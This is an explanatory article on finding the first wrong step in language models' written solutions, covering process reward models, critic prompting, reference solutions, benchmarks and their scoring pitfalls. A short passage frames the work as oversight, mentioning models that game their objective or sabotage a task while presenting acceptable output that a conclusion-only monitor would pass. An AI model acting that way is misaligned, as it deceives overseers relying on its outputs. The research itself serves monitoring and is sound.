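# Finding the First Wrong Step in a Model's Reasoning by Comparing Independent Solutions

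## The task and the role of reference solutions

Step-level error detection is the task of finding the earliest wrong step in a worked solution. The solutions come from large language models, which write out intermediate steps before answering a mathematical or scientific problem, a format called chain of thought. The checker is usually a language model too, and comparing the solution with others to the same problem can help it find the error. The solution being checked is the *candidate solution*. Any other solution given to the checker for comparison is a *reference solution*, which may itself be right or wrong.

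What counts as a step depends partly on formatting. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of hard physics questions, told each model to number its steps and perform one logical operation in each. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions with expert labels, started from free-form text and had another model redo the paragraph breaks, because some models started a new line every few words and others put a whole argument in one block.

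### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A solution can reach the correct final answer and still contain a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues asked mathematicians with doctoral-level training to look for errors in solutions that had reached the right answer. The mathematicians found a wrong step in 3.5 percent of the solutions to grade-school word problems and in 51.8 percent of the solutions to Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems.

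Those solutions came from open models of 2024, but stronger models also make false steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a false step. One question asked, in part, whether a mute on the bridge of a violin moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude of the resonance falls, but a fall in amplitude doesn't show that the frequency falls. The answer was right anyway because the mute also adds mass, which lowers the frequency. Only 2 of the 24 solutions were right by luck like this, with a gap in the argument that the conclusion depended on. In the others, the false step was in a branch that the model abandoned or repaired (eight cases), in a side remark (seven), or in a calculation whose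 exact result did not matter to the answer (seven).

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports rates at the high end of the range for false positives, which are right answers that rest on false reasoning. It covers 32 questions on which every right answer from a baseline model was a false positive. On these questions, the false-positive rate ranged from 4 in 29 for GPT-5 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini.

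Much of the information useful for training a model is in where a solution goes wrong. On hard problems, most sampled solutions contain an error somewhere, so a model learns little from being told only that a solution is wrong, as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Marking the first wrong step also shows which steps were correct up to that point.

People who oversee models worry that a model could game its objective or sabotage a task and still produce an acceptable output, which a monitor that checks only conclusions would pass. Yeadon and colleagues study physics errors as a harmless case with the same structure. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about teaching, where a school can easily filter out wrong answers, but a wrong derivation of a right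 answer is much harder to catch before it reaches the student. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) adds that accuracy on final answers gives researchers little help in debugging a model, whereas they can inspect written steps one at a time.

Locating an error also makes it easier to correct, because models that fail to find an error can often correct it once they are told where it is. Both *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) and *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) build on this finding. It is therefore useful to distinguish *detection*, saying whether a solution contains an error, from *localization*, naming the step where the first error occurs. Both concern the written argument, which may differ from the computation inside the model that produced the answer.

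### The first erroneous step

Take a problem P and a candidate solution with steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The first erroneous step is

min { i : sᵢ is wrong, given P and s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁ }

and the output is −1 if no step is wrong. A step is wrong if it makes a false claim or an invalid inference.

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) describe the same idea as a procedure. A checker reads the problem with the first step, then with the first two, and so on. Each time, it outputs YES or NO for the newest step, assuming that all earlier steps are right. The first NO marks the step it judges to be the first error. After a wrong step, the assumption is false, so the definition places no requirements on the checker's later outputs. The checker makes a soundness error if it accepts a wrong step and a completeness error if it rejects a right one. Balcan and colleagues consider soundness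 errors more serious in high-stakes uses, because the system then builds on the mistake, while a needless rejection often requires only another attempt.

An example from Zheng and colleagues shows the definition at work. The task is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model recalls that cosine repeats every 360°, then subtracts 360 to get cos 208°. Both steps are right. In the third step it invokes the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and concludes that cos 208° = cos(−28°). The rule is false, since the two sides have opposite signs. The fourth step turns cos(−28°) into cos 28°, which points to n = 28, when the right answer is 152. The first erroneous step is the third. (The benchmark counts from zero, so its label reads 2.)

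The fourth step is valid on its own because cosine is an even function. The result, that cos 208° equals cos 28°, is false only because of the third step. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) makes this distinction precise. It first identifies each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that suffices to check it. A step with a mistake of its own is a *native error*. A step that is valid in itself but has at least one wrong premise is an *accumulation error*, or inherited error.

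People can disagree about whether a step is wrong if its only error is inherited from an earlier step. If a model computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still give a wrong result. Zheng and colleagues therefore ask only for the earliest error, which may not be the one that makes the final answer wrong. In an example Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators, the correct label is step 2, which has a body falling from height 2R when the problem states R, even though a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical result.

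Long solutions bring a further difficulty, because recent models try things out, notice mistakes and start again. Under the rule of Yeadon and colleagues, proposing an approach, testing it and dropping it is exploration and no error. A false claim made along the way is an error, even if the model later repairs it. A solution that applies conservation of energy correctly and then abandons the idea is clean. One that applies it incorrectly before abandoning it has an error at that step. Exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement among their pilot annotators, and other groups have drawn the line elsewhere:

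- *InT* (2026) counts only a "critical error", one that later steps neither correct nor dispute.
- The instructions in *OPV* (2025) accept an entire solution if its conclusions are correct and at least one approach in it is sound.
- *ExComm* (2026) records both the step where an error enters and the step, if any, that corrects it.
- Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, label the steps after a mistake as well. A step that builds on the mistake is wrong; a step that corrects it, or opens a fresh approach without error, is right.

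Conventions also differ on true statements that lack a proof. Yeadon and colleagues accept an omitted derivation as long as it leads to nothing false, and Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification only when it affects the validity of the solution. The labels in *LeanPRM* (2026), which draw on the formal proof language Lean, mark the first unjustified step. Two judges can therefore each apply their own convention correctly and name different steps in the same solution.

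### From human labels to automatic critics

A *verifier* is any model or procedure that judges correctness. A *process reward model* is a verifier trained to judge each step of a solution, usually by scoring it. An *outcome reward model* learns only from whether the final answer was right. A *critic* is a language model that reads the candidate solution and reports errors in words.

The labels for early process reward models came from people. At DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a "major mistake", meaning a step with incorrect information or one the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. After cleaning, they had labels for 1,560 solutions to grade-school problems.

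In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI did the same kind of work on a far larger scale. They released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative one. The researchers mostly sent them solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, because the model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. After each step, the finished reward model estimates the probability that the step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. When used to pick the best of many sampled solutions, the model picked a correct one for 78.2 percent of the test problems, more than an outcome reward model did.

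Models trained to stop at the first mistake do less well on solutions that make a mistake and then correct it. Yang and colleagues tested three process reward models on solutions with correct final answers. The weakest, Math-Shepherd, accepted 79 percent of the error-free solutions but only 27 percent of those that contained a mistake and its correction. The best model's acceptance rate fell from 98 to 88 percent. Yang and colleagues count the rejections as failures, but if a corrected error still counts as an error, many of them would be correct detections.

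Human labels are expensive, and by the end of 2024 researchers were testing general-purpose models as critics. These models can be prompted to find errors without training on step labels, and they can explain their verdicts. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) ask a model to comment on each step, write a conclusion that includes the index of the first error, or −1 if there is none, and correct the solution. When the model saw only the candidate solution, it often approved wrong steps without really understanding the mathematics, which they call "rubber-stamping". To address this, they also showed the model a second solution.

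### Comparing a candidate with other solutions

The simplest way to use several solutions is *majority voting*, also known as self-consistency. A model solves the problem many times, and the system returns the most common final answer. Voting ignores the reasoning, and it fails whenever the most common answer is wrong. Zhao and colleagues drew 200 solutions from Gemini 1.5 Pro to a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The wrong answer 1 came up 124 times, and the correct answer, 601, came up once. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, measured how far voting fell short of perfect selection for small open models with four samples per problem. Perfect selection would have beaten the majority vote by 6 percentage points on grade-school problems and by 18 on JEEBench, a harder set of exam questions.

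Comparing the steps makes fuller use of the same solutions. The general procedure is to sample one or more reference solutions, compare them with the candidate, find a point where they disagree, decide which is right there, and report the candidate's step if it is wrong. The references should be *independently generated*, meaning that their author writes each one without seeing the candidate or the other references. Their errors may still be statistically dependent.

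In the cosine problem, a reference might use the correct rule cos θ = cos(360° − θ) and arrive at cos 152°. The two solutions agree as far as cos 208° and differ at the next step. The critic then needs a separate check to decide which solution is wrong. It can put θ = 0 into the candidate's rule, which gives cos 0° = cos 180°, or 1 = −1, so the candidate is wrong at step 3.

The system of Agrawal and colleagues follows this pattern to choose among answers. If the four samples agree on an answer, it stops. Otherwise, a checking model receives one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts, and a warning that at most one can be correct and all may be wrong. The checker quotes the facts from the problem that each solution relies on and marks whether the solution uses them as stated. It then finds the first step where the solutions diverge, judges each solution sound or flawed,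 and quotes the first flawed step. Stopping on agreement saves computation, but a correct answer with flawed reasoning goes unchecked whenever the other samples reach the same answer.

Two correct solutions may differ from the first line because one uses algebra and the other geometry, so a difference alone does not prove an error. *OPV* therefore instructs the verifier to treat a reference as a guide and not to fault a student for taking another route. When two steps contradict each other, the mistake may be in the reference. How much a critic can rely on the reference depends on where it came from.

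**Human-written references** let the critic assume the most. It can take both the answer and the argument as correct, so a contradiction counts against the candidate. Zheng and colleagues gave the datasets' own solutions to their annotators, who had hesitated over Olympiad problems when unsure of the correct approach. *ExComm* gives human-written references to a critic model because the critic would otherwise lack the intermediate facts on tasks that involve web searches. Lightman and colleagues showed their labelers the final answers but withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing the labelers towards one path.

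Theory gives some support to that caution. Balcan and colleagues prove that correct solutions can replace an expert judge of steps during training if each problem has only a small set of correct solutions and the learner receives all of them. A single reference rarely meets that condition. The answers supplied with a dataset can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, had reference answers that were incorrect or physically defective. A *trusted reference* is therefore one that is known, or merely said, to be correct.

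Some references are written by models and checked only against a known final answer. Tang and colleagues had seven models solve problems from a pool of 452,000 with known answers, sorted the solutions by final answer, and paired each candidate with a different solution that reached the correct answer. They reason that valid solutions to the same problem share underlying concepts and key strategies, however different they look, so a critic that has first analysed one is better prepared to judge another. The critic can trust the final answer of such a reference, but the steps leading to it have not been checked. The filter therefore keeps solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and these may be a large share of the correct answers on Olympiad problems.

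When the answer is unknown, the only available references are model-written solutions that nobody has checked. Zhao and colleagues work in this setting and give the verifier other sampled solutions for comparison, reasoning that disagreements signal where the errors may be. If two solutions assign different values to the same quantity, at least one of them is wrong, but the critic has no prior reason to blame the candidate. Agreement is harder to interpret because several solutions can share an error. For example, 124 of Gemini's 200 attempts at the AIME problem agreed on a wrong answer.

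## How step-level error detection is measured

To measure how well a critic finds errors, researchers need solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. They give the critic each problem and solution, then count how often its answer matches the label.

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early collection of this kind. A small mathematics model wrote its 2,999 solutions to grade-school word problems, including variants that ask for a program or work backwards from the answer to a missing input. Annotators decided whether each solution was sound and, if it wasn't, marked the first wrong step and explained the error. The model under test then had to do the same. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model tested, named the right step in 48.8 percent of the flawed solutions, and in 46.3 percent it also gave the right reason. Weaker models' scores dropped more when the explanation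 also had to be right. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, fell from 32.9 to 18.0 percent, so nearly half of the steps it named correctly came with a wrong explanation.

### ProcessBench

Later papers usually report scores on ProcessBench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. Its 3,400 cases use problems from four sets and solutions generated by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families.

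| Source of problems | Level | Solutions with an error | Solutions without | First three annotators agreed (with error / without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 207 | 193 | 66.7% / 95.9% |
| MATH | Competition | 594 | 406 | 59.4% / 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 661 | 339 | 52.8% / 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 759 | 241 | 47.8% / 80.1% |

Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Flawed solutions still outnumber error-free ones, especially at Olympiad level, because annotators found errors in many solutions that reached the right answer.

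Three experts first labeled each solution. If they disagreed, more experts joined, up to a total of five, until three had given the same label. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, which were about 30 percent of the total. They also discarded the few solutions (under 1 percent) that had a wrong final answer but no error the annotators could find.

The last column of the table shows that experts agree less often on where an error is than on whether a solution is free of errors. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on four in five of the clean solutions but on fewer than half of the flawed ones, and these figures cover only the solutions that were kept. Annotators in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues also agreed only weakly on the exact step. Discarding disputed cases makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removes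 many of the hardest errors, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

### The F1 score

Zheng and colleagues compute two accuracies from a critic's answers:

- *a*, the share of erroneous solutions for which the critic names exactly the labeled step;
- *c*, the share of correct solutions for which it returns −1.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*)

Take Llama-3.3-70B on the MATH problems. It named the right step in 257 of the 594 erroneous solutions, which is 43.3 percent, and passed 384 of the 406 correct ones, which is 94.6 percent. Its F1 is

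2 × 43.3 × 94.6 / (43.3 + 94.6) = 59.4

The ordinary average of the two accuracies would be 69. The harmonic mean is lower because it gives more weight to the smaller accuracy, which here is the model's accuracy on erroneous solutions.

A critic that approves everything has *a* = 0 and *c* = 100, so the numerator of its F1 is zero and its F1 is zero, though its ordinary average would be 50. A critic that finds fault with every solution also scores zero, because *c* = 0. Some models come close to approving everything. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 98.3 percent of the correct Omni-MATH solutions and located 0.9 percent of the errors, for an F1 of 1.8.

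A critic that detects every error but always names the next step instead scores zero, the same as one that detects none. A low *a* may therefore mean that the critic missed the errors or that it located them wrongly, and the published scores don't distinguish the two.

The name "F1" can also mislead, because it normally means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but calls it Balanced F1 to avoid the confusion. The headline ProcessBench figure is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on its four subsets, so the 400 grade-school cases count as much as each set of 1,000 harder ones.

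Process reward models score each step, and researchers usually identify the first wrong step by fixing a threshold and reporting the first step that scores below it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.5. For two models, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on GSM8K and kept it for the harder sets. Tuning the threshold on OlympiadBench instead would have raised the F1 of one of these models, Skywork-PRM-7B, on that set from 22.9 to 27.1.

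In the first results, from December 2024, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 and the best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, averaged 71.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, averaged 87.9. Nearly every model did worse on the Olympiad problems than on the grade-school ones, though o1-mini scored only about 11 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K.

### Proofs by stronger models

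Most ProcessBench problems have a single final answer. A critic that has seen the problem in training, or can solve it, may judge the solution by its answer and check the argument less closely. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify so that this shortcut would seldom work. They took 80 problems from ten recent Olympiad-level competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. After filtering, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. Of the samples, 78.5 percent are open-ended, so they have no short answer to match and must be judged by their argument.

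The annotators, who had the official solutions, spent more than 500 hours labeling every step. They passed a step only if it was correct and sufficiently supported. In one solution, Gemini made a general claim about polynomials but proved it for only one input. The annotators marked the step wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open critics, accepted it without mentioning the gap.

GPT-5 was the best of the 29 critics that Pandit and colleagues tested. Its Balanced F1 was 89.5 for judging whether a solution contained any error, but 69.7 for identifying the first one. Weaker critics scored much lower at finding the first error than they had on the same task in ProcessBench. Llama-3.3-70B fell from an average of 58.0 to 2.5, and the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3. The weak critics approved nearly every step, whether it was right or wrong.

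A critic's score also depends on which model wrote the solutions. The three models that wrote them also served as critics, and all three caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than those of the two stronger models. A benchmark built from older models' solutions may therefore overstate how well a critic will check newer models' work.

#### Is verifying easier than solving?

Many plans for supervising AI systems rely on a model being able to check work it could not have produced. Pandit and colleagues tested a version of this by having each of the three models judge its own solutions. For each problem, they recorded the share of steps the model got right (the solve rate) and the share of steps on which its verdict matched the annotators' (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. They conclude that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the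 model it checks.

The comparison sets a low bar, though. A model that approved all of its own steps would agree with the annotators only on the steps it had got right, so its agreement rate would equal its solve rate. To beat its solve rate, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The result shows that these models judge their own steps better than they would by approving all of them, which is a weaker claim than saying that checking a proof is easier than writing one. It also applies to labeling all steps, where scores are higher than for finding the first error.

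In the same study, however, Pandit and colleagues found that the ranking of critics by performance roughly followed the models' ability to solve very hard problems. They suggest that some level of solving ability may be a precondition for verifying.

### Errors written to order

With natural errors, researchers have to take whatever mistakes the models happen to make. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, wanted to know which kinds of error a verifier misses, so they produced the errors themselves. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K, the OpenAI dataset of human step labels, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include a mistake of a given type. The benchmark has 6,216 samples with 83,456 step labels, in nine categories under three headings:

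- *Soundness* covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a field where they don't apply, and false claims made with great confidence.
- *Sensitivity* covers missing conditions and statements altered so slightly that they still look right. It also includes correct alternative solutions, which the verifier should accept.
- *Simplicity* covers redundant steps and circular arguments.

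PRMBench also tests for redundant steps, which need not be false, so part of it falls outside the task of finding the first false claim or invalid inference. Process reward models do worst on this part. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, for example, scored 54.6 for simplicity, which covers redundancy, and 73.9 for soundness. The overall score combines results over all steps and gives no special weight to the first error. The best model in the original tests, a version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8 overall, and human testers scored 83.8.

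Pandit and colleagues object that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make by themselves. The positions of the errors give this some support. In PRMBench, solutions average 13.4 steps and the first error comes at step 7.8 on average, while in ProcessBench a large share of the errors occur within the first four to six steps. PRMBench's labels are also imperfect. Volunteers checked a tenth of its samples and found a little over 92 percent of the edits correct and reasonable.

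### Agents that use tools

A language model that works as an agent uses search engines, databases or other software and acts on the results. Some of its mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, can't be undone. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 records of such work, called trajectories, from five models on 200 tasks, ranging from answering questions with a search tool to long customer-service conversations. Annotators labeled 8,509 steps as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful). After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

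Fan and colleagues report two scores. Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the model's label matches the human one. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the model and the annotators put their first −1 on the same step, or in which neither used a −1. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode, reached 81.6 percent step accuracy and 65.8 percent first-error accuracy.

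The labeling rule helps explain the gap. If an agent goes wrong at step 3 of 10 and never recovers, steps 3 to 10 are all labeled −1. A critic that notices the problem only at step 4 gets nine of the ten labels right but misses the first error. Fan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that one early mistake leads to a series of later wrong steps that are easier to recognize than the original mistake.

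A critic that approves everything can score well above zero on first-error accuracy, because it gets credit for each error-free trajectory. The 65.8 percent is a first-error accuracy, not an F1, so it can't be compared with a ProcessBench average.

### How scores have moved

The best process reward model that Zheng and colleagues tested on ProcessBench in December 2024 averaged 56.5, and by the following year Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had reached 78.3. More recent work has tried to get similar results from smaller models. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reports 74.3 for a verifier with 4 billion parameters and 75.8 for one with 14 billion. The highest score in its comparison is still o1-mini's 87.9 from 2024, but the comparison includes no newer frontier model.

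Recent frontier models have been tested on the harder benchmarks instead. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues changed the prompt. The 2026 results come from AgentProcessBench, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.8 percent on finding the first error, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 62.4, the chat version of GPT-5.2 at 61.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 59.6. The thinking version of GPT-5.2 scored only 57.5 because it did worse than the chat version on tasks with many turns of tool use. Stronger models have come out since, so these numbers probably understate what the best current critics can do.

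### What a guesser would score

On Hard2Verify, random guessing would score a Balanced F1 of about 10 at finding the first error. This assumes a guesser who tosses a coin to decide whether there is an error and, if so, picks one of the nine or so steps at random. Pandit and colleagues instead take 50 as the chance score, which is right only for yes-or-no verdicts, and so describe the process reward models as worse than chance at this task. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's 37.3 is poor but well above chance.

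Someone who knows where errors tend to fall can beat random guessing without reading the solution. In October 2026, Naagarajan and Streif measured this advantage in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* by scoring three rules that ignore a solution's content: always name the first step, always the middle one, or always the last. To keep the comparison fair, they picked the best rule on one random half of the cases and scored it on the other half, then averaged the scores over 2,000 such splits. This average is the *position baseline*, and a critic should be judged only by how much it improves on it.

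On the 2,221 erroneous ProcessBench solutions, the three rules' accuracy ranges from 15.7 percent on Omni-MATH to 22.7 percent on MATH, within about 5 points of a random pick. Always naming the second step (the third for OlympiadBench) does better because the errors cluster early, and it is right in 22 to 28 percent of cases.

Naagarajan and Streif then had two fairly small models judge 200 erroneous solutions from each set. Qwen2.5-7B correctly identified the first wrong step in 52.0 percent of the GSM8K solutions, compared with 19.3 percent for the best of the three rules. On Omni-MATH, the gap was smaller, at 33.0 percent to 22.5 percent. Mistral-Small-24B also beat the rules on every set, but its lead on the two Olympiad sets was not statistically significant. So even small critics use the mathematical content of a solution to find the error, though on hard problems guessing can achieve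 much of their raw accuracy.

A guesser could use the same knowledge to name the second step in a random two thirds of the Omni-MATH solutions and mark the rest correct. The second step is the first wrong one in about 24 percent of erroneous solutions, so the guesser would locate 16 percent of the errors and mark 33 percent of the correct solutions correct, for an F1 of about 22. Four of the five publicly available process reward models in the original ProcessBench tests scored below this on Omni-MATH, and the fifth, Math-Shepherd, scored 23.8.

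Position matters far more on some agent benchmarks. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents that mostly fail by giving up, and the convention is to label the point where the agent gave up as the error. On three datasets of this kind, always naming the last step matched the label in 67 to 96 percent of failed runs, and GPT-4o did worse on all three even though it read the runs. They also replayed the runs to look for a step after which success was no longer possible. In the 38 failures that had such a step, the best position rule found it 44 percent of the time, about as often as a random guess would in runs this short. The high scores therefore came from the labeling convention. The same check would be useful for AgentProcessBench, where many of the first errors in the question-answering tasks occur at step 1.

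### Why scores from different papers may not be comparable

The same model can get very different scores on the same material, depending on what the researchers ask of it and how they count.

| Model and material | One procedure | Another procedure |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, ProcessBench average | Name the exact step: 87.9 | Name the step and give a valid correction: 58.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, ProcessBench average (Zheng and colleagues) | One answer per case: 49.1 | Majority of eight answers: 71.5 |
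| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first error on Hard2Verify (Pandit and colleagues) | Asked for the index: 52.5 | Asked to label every step: 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, erroneous GSM8K solutions | May answer "no error": 36.7% (Zheng and colleagues) | Asked only for the wrong step: 52.0% (Naagarajan and Streif) |

The two scores for o1-mini differ by 29 points because they measure different tasks. Under the standard protocol, the critic only has to locate the error. Under the other, it must also repair the solution, so it can identify the right step and still fail the case. The lower score is not evidence that o1-mini locates errors badly, and comparing it with another model's standard score can give the wrong ranking.

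The number of answers sampled per case matters almost as much. Zheng and colleagues ran the open models eight times on each case and took the most common verdict, but they ran GPT-4o and o1-mini once. QwQ-32B-Preview beats GPT-4o in their main results but falls 13 points behind when it also gets a single answer per case. Voting doesn't always help. It lowered Llama-3-70B's average from 36.7 to 29.1, and on Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues found that voting among quick judgements by gpt-oss-20B brought no real gain in labeling steps. Letting the model think longer raised its score on that task from 59.7 to 70.9.

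The wording of the task has less consistent effects. Asking for a verdict on every step, and counting the first step judged wrong as the model's answer, helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, perhaps because they examined each step more closely. It lowered Seed-OSS-36B's score by almost 12 points. The higher figure in the last row of the table comes from a test in which every solution contained an error and the model only had to locate it. This rules out the most common failure, which is approving a flawed solution.

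Some comparisons also use different samples for different models. To save money, Song and colleagues ran o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 of the 6,216 PRMBench cases, but they list the results in the same table as those of models tested on all the cases. The benchmarks aren't interchangeable either. Zhang and colleagues report that o1-mini beats their 14-billion-parameter verifier by 12 points on ProcessBench but loses to it by almost 6 on PRMBench.

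### Scores obtained with a reference

The annotators for ProcessBench, Hard2Verify and AgentProcessBench had reference solutions while they worked, but critics normally get none. The benchmarks therefore partly measure whether a critic can work out for itself what a correct solution would look like.

Giving a critic a reference substantially changes the task, even if the reference is only a trusted final answer. In ProcessBench, 1,700 of the 2,221 erroneous solutions end in a wrong answer. A critic given the right answer can detect that each of these contains an error by comparing answers, and only has to locate it. The other 521 reach the right answer through a false step, so the critic still has to check their reasoning to detect an error.

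Published results on agents give an idea of how much a reference helps. According to figures collected by Naagarajan and Streif, AgenTracer-8B, a model trained to find the decisive mistake in failed runs by teams of agents, identified the right step in 42.9 percent of 126 runs when it had the correct answer to the task and in 37.3 percent when it did not. To measure what a reference adds on ProcessBench, researchers have to run the same critic with and without it, using the same prompt and number of samples. Comparing the critic's score with published averages would mix the effect of the reference with other differences in procedure.

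## Checking steps without a reference solution

A critic can look for the first wrong step using only the problem and the candidate solution. Reference solutions take extra work to produce and read, so they are worth using only if the critic does better with them than without them.

### Prompted critics

The simplest method is to prompt a general-purpose model, which usually writes a paragraph about each step in order and then gives its verdict. This needs no training, so developers can switch to a stronger model as soon as one is available.

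*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) describes how such critics fail. A critic makes an *under-critical* mistake when it accepts a flawed solution and an *over-critical* one when it rejects a correct solution. It can also notice that a solution is flawed but misidentify which step is wrong. The paper calls a critic's general tendency to accept or reject steps its *strictness*.

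They give examples of both mistakes from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the correct result is x + 59. The critic repeated the faulty working instead of redoing the sum, and approved it. Another solution computed the area of a 4-by-5-yard rectangle. The critic rejected the step because of which side it treated as the length, though the area is 20 square yards either way.

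The obvious remedy for an under-critical model is to tell it to be more critical. On Hard2Verify, the benchmark of Olympiad-level proofs, this had a price:

| Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, Hard2Verify | Errors located | Correct solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 12.8% | 94.0% | 22.4 |
| Prompt asking for more criticism | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 |
| The same prompt, majority of eight verdicts | 18.8% | 92.1% | 31.2 |
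| The same prompt, with VerifySteer | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4 |

The stricter prompt located about 5 percentage points more of the errors but approved 15 points fewer of the correct solutions. Taking the majority of eight verdicts restored most of the lost approvals but hardly raised the share of errors located. This would be expected if the false rejections vary from run to run while the missed errors are mostly the same ones each time, because repeated sampling can't fix a mistake that the critic makes nearly every time.

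The last row of the table comes from an experiment on the model's internal activations. Zhou and colleagues had a critic check each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times and kept those where it sometimes found the error and sometimes approved everything. They recorded the activations at the paragraph break just before the critic discussed the wrong step, then subtracted the average for acceptances from the average for rejections to get a direction. Adding this direction to the activations during new checks made Qwen3-8B stricter. A second direction, built from correct solutions, made it more lenient. On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, the best settings cut under-critical mistakes by 33 percent and over-critical ones by 57 percent.

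So the critic leans towards a verdict before it writes anything about the step, and some of its written analysis only justifies that verdict. Zhou and colleagues had suspected this from reading the failures.

Making every check stricter, or every check more lenient, improves one kind of accuracy and lowers the other. VerifySteer, the full method, therefore begins with a small classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether the solution is correct, and makes the critic stricter or more lenient accordingly. It helped most with FARE-20B, a model already trained as a verifier, which located 37.3 percent of the errors in Hard2Verify, up from 28.5 percent, and also passed more of the correct solutions. The critic evidently contained some information about the errors that its judgments hadn't reflected, though it still missed or misplaced more than 60 percent of them.

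### Labels from sampled completions

Process reward models need step labels for training, and experts are expensive. *Rollout labeling* replaces them with sampling. It takes a problem with a known final answer and a candidate solution, cuts the solution off after step t, and has a model complete it N times. If K of the N completions reach the known answer, the score of step t is

q̂ₜ = K / N

This is the soft label. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 if none does. The method labels every step, and the first 0 marks the supposed first error. It needs the known answer only to make the labels, and the finished reward model works without one.

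Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, made the method popular. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and sampled eight completions per step with a 7-billion-parameter model. Without using any human step labels, they labeled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems. They acknowledged that their definition introduces some noise. Researchers still use both kinds of label, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes.

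The weakness is that a step can have high potential and still be wrong. Suppose a farm has 16 eggs, the family eats 3 and bakes with 4, and the rest sell for $2 each. The answer is $18. A candidate solution begins, "The family uses 3 + 4 = 6 eggs." Of eight completions, three use the 6, calculate that ten eggs are sold, and get $20. The other five recalculate from the original problem, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, and get $18. The wrong step scores 5/8, or 0.625, and its hard label is 1, so a reward model trained on this label learns to treat the step as correct.

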